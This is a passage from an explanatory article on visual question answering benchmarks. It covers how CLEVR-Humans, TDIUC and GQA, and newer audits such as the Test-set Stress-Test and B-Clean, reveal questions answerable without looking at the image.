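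CLEVR-Humans uses the same computer-generated scenes as CLEVR, so it tests new wording and some new skills but not the ability to recognise objects in photographs. The last two columns of the table below give accuracy before and after extra training on the human questions.

| Model | CLEVR | CLEVR-Humans, before | CLEVR-Humans, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 46.8 | 27.5 | 36.5 |
| CNN+LSTM | 52.3 | 37.7 | 43.2 |
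| Attention with multi-layer classifier | 73.2 | 50.4 | 57.6 |
| Program-based, 18,000 programs | 95.4 | 54.0 | 66.6 |
| FiLM | 97.7 | 56.6 | 75.9 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 57.4 | 81.5 |

MAC led the attention network by almost 26 points on CLEVR but by only 7 points on the human questions before extra training. Most of the progress on CLEVR therefore did not carry over to differently worded questions, even about the same pictures. The question-only model's score fell by 19 points, so the hints it had learned from the templates were of little use elsewhere.

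Extra training recovered much of the lost accuracy. Part of the gain may come from learning what people tend to ask, since these workers also wrote their questions while looking at the picture. But the question-only model gained 9 points and MAC gained 24, far more than better guessing alone could explain. FiLM gained 19 points even though Perez and colleagues retrained only the part that reads the question, so its visual part must already have been able to supply much of what the new questions required.

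Learning new vocabulary was not enough to answer some questions. After the extra training, FiLM could handle "What shape is reflecting in the large cube?" But when asked which shape would be most common if all the cubes were removed, it answered "rubber". The program-based model could not properly represent "What color is the object with a unique shape?" because it had no module for finding a unique shape.

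CLEVR-Humans and CLEVR-CoGenT remained in use long after models had mastered the original questions. *Learning to Reason Iteratively and Parallelly for Complex Visual Reasoning Scenarios* (2024), for example, tests a newer model on both.

### TDIUC: scoring each kind of question separately

Photographs do not come with a complete list of their contents, but researchers can still control which questions they ask and how they score the answers. Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, did both with the dataset TDIUC (Task Driven Image Understanding Challenge). It has 1,654,167 questions about 167,437 pictures. Some of the questions come from the datasets VQA v1 and Visual Genome. A program generated others from existing labels, and volunteers wrote the rest.

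The questions fall into 12 types, such as counting, colour, sport and the presence of an object. Ordinary accuracy depends heavily on the largest types. There are 657,134 questions about whether an object is present and only 521 about what an object is for. Kafle and Kanan therefore calculate the accuracy a_t for each type t and average the results:

mean per type = (1/12) Σ_t a_t

They also report the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the 12 question types, 12 / Σ_t (1/a_t), which drops sharply if a model does badly on even one type. A stricter version calculates accuracy separately for each distinct answer, then averages these accuracies within each type. A model that always answers "two" to counting questions then gets credit for only one of the 16 possible counts.

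These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Mean per type | Mean per type and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for each type | 51.15 | 31.11 | 15.63 |
| Question only | 62.74 | 39.31 | 21.46 |
| Simple network, question and picture | 81.07 | 60.87 | 31.36 |
| MCB without attention | 79.20 | 65.75 | 39.81 |
| MCB with attention | 81.86 | 67.90 | 42.24 |

The choice of score changes the ranking. The simple network beats MCB without attention on ordinary accuracy but loses to it by almost five points on the mean per type. Counting each answer equally also shows how much a model relies on common answers. It lowers the score of MCB with attention from 93.06% to 38.53% on questions about the type of scene, where the five most common answers cover more than 80% of the questions.

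Half of the object-presence questions have the answer "yes" and half "no". To make the "no" questions harder, the program gave priority to absent objects related to something in the picture, such as a truck rather than a couch for a street scene. The question-only model still scored 69.06%. As with CLEVR's existence questions, balancing "yes" and "no" overall did not make them equally likely for each question. Some objects presumably appear in the pictures more often than they are plausible choices for a "no" question.

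The balance did make a large difference to what models learned. When trained on VQA v1 and Visual Genome, where people seldom ask about missing objects, MCB with attention correctly answered 86.3% of these questions when the answer was "yes" and 11.2% when it was "no". After training on TDIUC, it scored 95.02% and 92.26%, so the model could learn the task, but its earlier training data had rarely required it to.

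### Questions that do not apply to the picture

TDIUC's most unusual type is the absurd question, which asks about something the picture does not contain. A question about a horse's colour is absurd for a photograph of a kitchen, and the correct answer is "does not apply". The same question also appears with a picture of a horse. Kafle and Kanan wanted to force models to check the picture before answering.

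The absurd questions were meant to discourage guessing, but they partly backfired by giving the question-only model a new answer to guess. It scored 96.71% on absurd questions, but only 6.77% when the same questions came with pictures for which they made sense. It had learned that certain questions are usually absurd and answered "does not apply" whatever the picture showed. Absurd questions are about 22% of the dataset, so they supplied roughly a third of the model's overall score of 62.74%.

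Absurd questions are a good test only when models are also scored on the genuine versions of the same questions. MCB with attention scored 84.82% on the absurd questions, lower than the question-only model, but 68.83% on the genuine versions.

### GQA: functional programs for photographs

GQA comes closest to bringing CLEVR's whole method to photographs. It uses scene graphs that people had written for Visual Genome's photographs. Hudson and Manning first had to clean these up by merging synonyms, removing unnatural relations and using object detectors to check that an object really was absent or unique. They then automatically generated 22 million questions about 113,018 pictures and paired each question with a functional program. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the program selects the table, checks that it is white, finds the apple on it and looks up its colour.

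The programs make it possible to balance the answers at two levels. The global level groups all questions that ask for the same kind of answer, such as a colour. The local level also groups them by subject, so the colours of apples form one group and the materials of tables another. Balancing at the local level prevents an excess of red apples from being offset by green trees in the total.

Within each group, a program goes through the answers from the most common to the least common. At each step, it discards questions until those with the answers covered so far outnumber the rest by no more than a set ratio. Suppose 700 of 1,000 questions about apples have the answer "red" and the ratio is 1.5. The program keeps 450 of those 700, which is 1.5 times the 300 questions with other answers. Always answering "red" would then score 60% at this point instead of 70%. The program then applies the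 limit to the two most common answers together, and so on.

It also limits how much neighbouring answers can differ in frequency and never changes their order. Red remains the most common colour for apples, because Hudson and Manning wanted to weaken real tendencies without removing them. After this and some further filtering, 1.7 million questions remained, and the entropy of the answers had risen by 72%.

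Models and people achieved these scores, in percent. Open questions ask for an answer such as a colour or an object, and binary questions have two possible answers. The consistency score is explained below.

| | Open | Binary | All | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the local group | 16.99 | 47.53 | 31.31 | 54.34 |
| Question only | 22.69 | 61.90 | 41.07 | 68.68 |
| CNN+LSTM | 31.80 | 63.26 | 46.55 | 74.57 |
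| BottomUp (2017 VQA challenge winner) | 34.83 | 66.64 | 49.74 | 78.71 |
| MAC | 38.91 | 71.23 | 54.06 | 81.59 |
| People | 87.4 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 98.4 |

The question-only model scored nearly ten points higher than guessing the most common answer in each local group, so the wording still contained hints that the grouping had missed. Hudson and Manning also found that MAC was more accurate on questions with more words, and they suggest that longer questions may offer more cues. MAC was less accurate on questions that required more reasoning steps.

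The clearest evidence that results on CLEVR don't fully carry over to photographs comes from MAC, which was tested on both CLEVR and GQA. It beat the question-only model by 52 points on CLEVR but by only 13 on GQA. It also did better than people on CLEVR but was 35 points behind them on GQA. The two versions of MAC differ somewhat in their settings and image features, but that is unlikely to explain much of the gap. GQA has 1,878 possible answers, compared with 28 in CLEVR, and far more kinds of object than CLEVR's 96.

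Weaker recognition is one reason for the drop, since MAC's accuracy rose when Hudson and Manning gave it the scene graph instead of the photograph. Language is another, since replacing the English questions with their functional programs raised its score from 53.8% to 59.7%. Neither change would have helped much if MAC had simply been unable to reason about what it recognised and read.

The consistency score tests for contradictions like FiLM's. If a model correctly answers that there is a red apple to the left of a white plate, it should also answer that the plate is to the right of the apple. The score is the model's accuracy on such follow-up questions. MAC got almost one in five of them wrong, while people got fewer than one in fifty wrong. The question-only model scored 68.68%, which shows that guessing earns some credit, so the differences between models mean more than the scores themselves.

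GQA's questions are still machine-generated, and Hudson and Manning tested whether training on them helps a model answer questions written by people. MAC trained on GQA scored 52.1% on VQA v2, and further training on VQA v2 raised this to 60.5%. MAC trained on VQA v2 from the start scored 68.3%. MAC trained on VQA v2 scored 39.8% on GQA, slightly less than GQA's question-only model. Further training on GQA raised this to 46.5%, compared with 54.06% for MAC trained only on GQA.

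## How can a benchmark's makers find the questions that need no image?

The question-only score on GQA shows that hints remain in the wording, but not which questions contain them. Most current benchmarks are harder to check because their questions have no functional programs. Their makers have three main tools: withholding the image from existing models, training a text-only model on the test's own questions, and deleting or rewriting the questions that either check identifies.

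### Withholding the image

The simplest audit gives a vision-language model the question and any answer options, but no image. Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. They left the prompts unchanged, so a prompt might still include an instruction to answer "based on the provided medical image". Without images, the models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy with images. The figures for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests at the upper end.

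Such scores are possible because the models seldom mention that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 open questions about pictures that did not exist, such as one asking what tissue a microscope slide showed. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. GPT-5 identified the tissue as kidney, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle.

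Other audits have found similar blind scores. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) checked 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks with five smaller models from different companies, collecting eight answers per model to each question. Without the images, the models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge in many subjects.

An average can hide large differences between domains. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tested five models on questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by 77.3 points in one domain and by only 1.2 in another.

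Ahmed and colleagues also calculate how much ignoring the image costs a model in training. The cost is the drop in conditional entropy when the image, V, is known as well as the question:

lowest loss without the image − lowest loss with it = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q, V)

Suppose 95% of the bananas in the training data are yellow, 5% are green, and the picture always shows which colour a banana is. Ignoring the picture then loses an average of 0.29 bits of information per question. If the two colours were equally common, it would lose 1 bit.

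### How much of a blind score is luck

Asadi and colleagues divide a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and call the result the mirage score. This ratio does not correct for guessing. On a yes/no test, a model that scores 70% with the images and 50% by guessing without them gets a mirage score of 71%, even though it got no information from the text. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, consists of 430 yes/no questions about medical scans.

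A fairer ratio subtracts the score expected from random guessing, c, from both figures:

corrected ratio = (blind accuracy − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered without the image on three multiple-choice benchmarks, which is enough to calculate it. MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) have five options per question, so c is 20%. MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, has four options in the form they used, so c is 25%. All figures are percentages.

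| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Plain ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
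| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |

The correction lowers the average from 63% to 47%, which is still high for tests of vision. The counts also conflict with the paper's claim that blind accuracy exceeded the extra accuracy from images in every pairing. For Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, blind accuracy was 32.1% and the images added 36.7 points. The counts may come from a separate run.

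Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them. A model that scores higher with images therefore does not always score higher without them, and one model's score without images is a poor guide to another's.

### Whether the model knows that the image is missing

Blind scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess, its accuracy was lower than with the usual blind prompt on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. On MMMU-Pro, the model did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and the same in two.

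They infer that a model answering as if it had the image draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark, while one told to guess relies on more obvious clues. That is possible, but the experiment covers a single model, and the added sentence may simply have made it reason differently. Whatever the explanation, makers who look for questions that need no image by asking a model to guess will probably miss some.

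Their prompts also named the benchmark, which can raise blind accuracy, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the models had learned the structure of these public datasets, or some of the test questions themselves, from the web.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) had a very different result. It has 522 questions that people can answer at a glance, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. People scored 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. In three attempts without them, it answered 67 questions correctly at least once, but only four all three times.

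Many of the blind successes were lucky. One question was whether a rower passed in front of another boat or behind it. The model correctly answered "behind", then changed its answer on the next two attempts. Other questions contain a hint. When asked what had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, the model answered "a flash flood" and invented uprooted trees as evidence.

The answer format explains part of the contrast with the other benchmarks. Answers to *Humanity's Sixth Sense* are free text and must meet every point on a marking list, so a model cannot pick from a set of options. The blind prompt also told the model not to guess if it lacked the information, the opposite of what Asadi and colleagues did. The 6.6% is therefore a low estimate of what GPT-6 Astra could get from the text, and the test is worth repeating with a prompt that encourages guessing.

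This problem will grow if developers teach models to decline to answer. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models to point out when a picture was blank or mismatched. Before the training, the models gave unsupported answers to between 45% and 88% of such inputs. Afterward, they did so for between 3% and 18%, though some also declined more questions with valid pictures. A model trained this way would get a low blind score on any benchmark, even if many of the questions could be answered without the picture.

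### Training a text-only model on the test itself

Withholding the image shows which questions a model can already answer without it, but not which ones it could learn to answer from regularities in the questions. The question-only models of 2015 got their scores by learning such regularities from a training set, which many current benchmarks don't have.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, solve this with cross-validation. Their Test-set Stress-Test works as follows:

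1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal parts.
2. Train a text-only language model on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the parts.
3. Score the model on the fifth part, which it has not seen.
4. Repeat until each part has been the unseen one.

Every question then has a score from a model that never trained on it. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option. For numerical questions, it depends on how close the model's answer is to the correct one. A high score means the question can probably be answered without the image. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The procedure took 36 minutes on one processor for a benchmark of 5,130 questions.

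They also score the same model before training. The difference between the two scores is what the model learned from the test's own text:

gain = score after training on the other parts − score before training

The table shows results in percent. The last column, GPT-4o's blind accuracy on multiple-choice questions, is not directly comparable to the others because the model and the scoring both differ.

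| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not given |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

VSI-Bench asks about sizes, distances and directions in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench asks about counts, positions and depth in pictures. Both generate questions from templates, as CLEVR does, and both contain many patterns that the model could learn from the text alone. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2", which was also the most common count in VQA v1. When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, the answer is books in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase in none of the 42 that mention one.

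A model can also guess an object's size without seeing it if objects of that kind are all about the same size. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model can answer "90" and almost always be close. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so their size is much harder to guess. Brown and colleagues built a second, simpler predictor from features such as the average size of each kind of object. It scored 61.4% on the size questions, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that uses only how often each answer occurs.

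A blind test alone would have missed much of this. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored close to chance, with 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2% on MMStar, which its makers designed to require vision. After training, it gained 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 on MMStar.

The patterns also affect models that never train on the test. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about different rooms, then trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so the first figure alone is not good evidence that the model became much better at judging space.

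The measured gain depends on details of the method. Before training, Qwen2-7B often began its CV-Bench answers with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave these answers the credit a random guess would earn on average. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points, but most of the increase would have come from the model learning to format its answers. Questions about the same room can also end up in different parts of the test and share clues. Keeping these questions together reduced the VSI-Bench gain only slightly, to 17.0 points.

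### Knowledge from elsewhere and patterns in the test

GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, but Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from the text of the other questions. Brown and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing two kinds of shortcut. Knowledge-based shortcuts rely on what a model learned before it was exposed to the benchmark, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, while statistical shortcuts rely on patterns in the benchmark's own questions and answers, such as how often the answer to a counting question is two.

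Results from three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision support this. Brown and colleagues found that blind scores on MMMU rose with the size of the language model, while those on VSI-Bench stayed flat. Larger models encode more facts about chemistry and art history, but these don't help them guess how many chairs are in a particular room.

The two kinds overlap. The size of a dishwasher is general knowledge, but Qwen2-7B could also learn it from other questions in the test. Subtracting the score before training removes only the knowledge that Qwen2-7B could already express. That score also reflects both knowledge of a subject and memory of leaked test questions, so the method cannot show which of the two explains GPT-4o's result on MMMU.

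A small gain is weaker evidence than a large one, because a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. The gain also depends on how it is measured. On MMMU, it is −0.7 points in the probability given to the correct option but +5.4 points in the share of questions answered correctly.

The two problems need different repairs. Makers can remove a statistical shortcut by changing the mix of answers, for example by including pictures of rooms with one chair or six. Changing the mix doesn't fix a question whose answer is in textbooks. Makers have to make such a question depend on something particular to the picture, or accept that it tests knowledge as well as vision.

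If a benchmark has a training set, its makers can train a text-only model on it. Asadi and colleagues took a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters and trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every vision-language model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training.

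The result is weak evidence about radiologists' skill. Unlike the program, they had not studied 100,000 of the dataset's questions and answers, and the paper does not describe how they took the test. As in the comparison with people who answered VQA v1 blind, the program had an advantage unrelated to looking at pictures. But the experiment does show that outscoring the radiologists on ReXVQA is not evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

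Auditing the training set and auditing the test can reveal different faults. Patterns in the training set come from the way the makers produced all their questions. Selecting the final test questions may accidentally add other patterns, which only an audit of the test will find.

### Deleting the questions that models answer blind

Once the makers have a list of suspect questions, they can delete them. MMStar's makers excluded candidate questions that language models had answered correctly without the image, then chose the final set by hand. MMMU-Pro began by removing the MMMU questions that text-only models could answer.

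These filters work only while the models used for filtering are representative of the models being tested. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 47.9% of MMMU-Pro's questions without the images, almost twice the rate expected from guessing among four options. Newer models may have learned more in training than the models used for filtering, or their training data may include MMMU-Pro questions that have appeared on the web since its release.

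Asadi and colleagues therefore propose to filter anew for each comparison. Their method, B-Clean, has three required steps:

1. Test every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Delete every question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Compare the models, with images, on the questions that are left.

They applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. This left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, 514 of MedXpertQA-MM's 2,000 and 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730, or roughly a quarter of each.

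Many of the deleted questions were probably sound. If m models each guess at random among n options, the chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − (1 − 1/n)^m

If three models guess at random, the chance that at least one answers a question correctly is 49% with five options and 58% with four. B-Clean would therefore delete about half of a benchmark whose text gave no clues to the answers. With ten models and four options, it would delete 94%.

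The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many questions were deleted because of lucky guesses. Suppose some questions can be worked out from the text by at least one of the three models, and all three guess independently on the rest. For 23% of MicroVQA to remain, the models must have worked out about 55% of its questions and guessed another 22% correctly. For MMMU-Pro, the figures are about 41% and 34%. Models that tend to make the same guesses would cause fewer lucky deletions, so these estimates of luck are on the high side.

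GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after cleaning, below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because B-Clean deletes every question the model answered correctly without the image. A model that gave the same answers with and without the image would therefore score zero on the cleaned version. For this reason, Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with those of models outside the procedure.

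They also report that second and third place swapped on two of the three benchmarks. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5.1 by 68.2% to 67.1%, a difference of about five questions. But GPT-5.1 had led by eight points on the full version, so much of that lead came from questions that one of the models could answer without the image.

MMGist uses a more lenient rule. Yuan and colleagues deleted a question if their five models averaged more than 50% on it without the image, or more than 80% if it was a yes/no question. This removed 40.7% of the 23,250 questions. One model's lucky guess isn't enough to delete a question. Even if each model guessed at random and always repeated its guess, a four-option question would be deleted only if at least three of the five were right, which happens about 10% of the time. The drawback is that a question stays in the test if only one or two of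 the models can reliably answer it without the image.

They then removed questions that nearly all models get right with the image, and questions with wrong or ambiguous answers, which left 7,262. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, though removing easy questions necessarily lowers scores. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the full and reduced sets. GPT-5 dropped from fifth place to eighth, and the top three stayed the same. Across a wide range of models, weak questions seem to inflate scores more than they change rankings.

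### Comparing the deletions with random ones

Deleting the questions that a model answers correctly without the images will lower its blind score, so a lower score does not prove that the test has improved. Brown and colleagues look at the gap between a model's scores with and without the images, and compare each deletion method with deleting the same number of questions at random.

Their automatic method deletes a batch of the questions that score highest in the Stress-Test, retrains the text-only predictor on the rest, and repeats. Retraining matters because each deletion changes the mix of answers. If the makers delete many questions with the answer "2", another count becomes the best guess.

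For VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues also wrote filters by hand for each question type, using clues such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The table shows the results for the version of LLaVA-Video-7B they had trained on the template questions, with gaps in percentage points.

| Method | Questions deleted | Gap after deletion | Gap after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
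| None | 0% | 12.4 | not applicable |
| Automatic, multiple-choice and numerical questions ranked separately | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Automatic, within each question type | 54.0% | 14.1–14.7 | 12.2–12.4 |
| Filters written by hand | 54.0% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

The random control shows that the choice of which questions to delete caused the wider gap, and that the first automatic version had almost no effect. On MMMU, where the Stress-Test had found little to learn, deleting 100 questions changed another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, which is within the range for random deletions (4.6 to 8.8). This is weak evidence that the method does no harm where there is nothing to fix, because the same model's gap also hardly changed on the filtered VSI-Bench.

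The benefit varied between models. The hand-written filters widened the gap for Cambrian-S, a video model built for spatial reasoning, from 19.2 to 26.0 points. The gap changed by less than a point for four of the seven models tested, all of which had already relied less on the patterns.

Even the best filter deleted useful questions. The gap rose from 12.4 to 16.7 points after it removed 54% of the questions, so the deleted ones must have had an average gap of about 8.7 points. The video had therefore helped the model with many of them.

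The filters also changed what the test measures. They deleted 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, leaving 54 medium-difficulty questions and 212 easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the filtered set as a separate benchmark. They did not run the Stress-Test on it again, so it may contain new patterns.

The choice of predictor strongly affects which questions are deleted. Of the 200 VSI-Bench questions the language model selected for deletion, only 68 were among the 1,000 selected by the simpler predictor, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The two predictors rank questions differently, since the language model's ranking subtracts what it could predict before training, but replacing Qwen2-7B with another language model also changed about 40% of its top 1,000 questions. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single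 correct set of questions to delete.

A filtered benchmark can also seem less biased than it is. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, studied tests of whether a model can recognise that a picture does not contain the answer. They trained a small network to predict from the question alone whether it was answerable. On an existing test, MM-UPD, the network was right 90.17% of the time, much as the question-only model had learned to spot TDIUC's absurd questions. For their own benchmark, He and Chen used a network of this kind to discard predictable questions, and its accuracy on the final version was 48.22%. But they used features from the same model for both filtering and checking, so a network using another model's features might still predict which questions are answerable.

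Their audit also found a shortcut in the images, which a text-only check can miss. TUBench, another test of this kind, makes some questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A network that saw only the picture identified nearly all of the unanswerable questions, presumably by detecting the blanks.

Brown and colleagues let a benchmark's makers choose whether to delete a question, rewrite it, vary the answers or accept the bias. For questions about size, they suggest choosing objects whose sizes vary more within each kind. The paired photographs of VQA v2 are also a form of rewriting. The alternatives to deletion take more work, but they preserve the test's coverage.

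### Sorting questions by what they need

A blind test divides questions into those a model answered and those it did not. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (October 2026), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues try to sort them more finely. Their method, SRCoD, gives each question one of four labels: answerable from the text alone, from the image alone, from either, or only from both together.

The method collects answers from a pool of models under four conditions: with both the image and the text, with each alone, and with neither. From these it estimates the probability that an average model would answer correctly in each condition. If p₀, p_v, p_t and p_vt are the probabilities with nothing, the image, the text and both, the scores for the four labels are

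- either is enough: min(p_v, p_t) − p₀
- the image is enough: p_v − max(p_t, p₀)
- the text is enough: p_t − max(p_v, p₀)
- both are necessary: p_vt − max(p_v, p_t)

Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question has a probability of 0.25 with neither the image nor the text, 0.30 with the image, 0.35 with the text and 0.90 with both. The scores are 0.05, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.55, so the question needs both. B-Clean would delete it if any of its models happened to guess the answer.

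SRCoD combines the models' answers with an estimate, made directly from the content of each question, of how much the text and the image each reveal about the answer. It needs this estimate because, if none of the models in the pool could read charts, every chart question would look odd from their answers alone. The estimate guides the fit, and has more weight when it clearly favours one label.

Zhang and colleagues compared the labels with human judgements of 3,000 questions from MMMU and two other benchmarks. SRCoD's labels matched the human judgements 61.3% of the time on average, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method and 25% for random labels. Comparing the models' raw accuracy in the four conditions gave 41.5%. On MMMU, SRCoD's labels matched only 54.8% of the time.

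A method whose labels differ from people's on nearly four in ten questions is too inaccurate to delete questions automatically, but it could help reviewers decide which questions to check first. The human labels are also uncertain. For example, one question asks for the capital of Wyoming and includes a map with the state highlighted. Someone who knows the capital can answer without the map, but someone who doesn't can't answer even with it.
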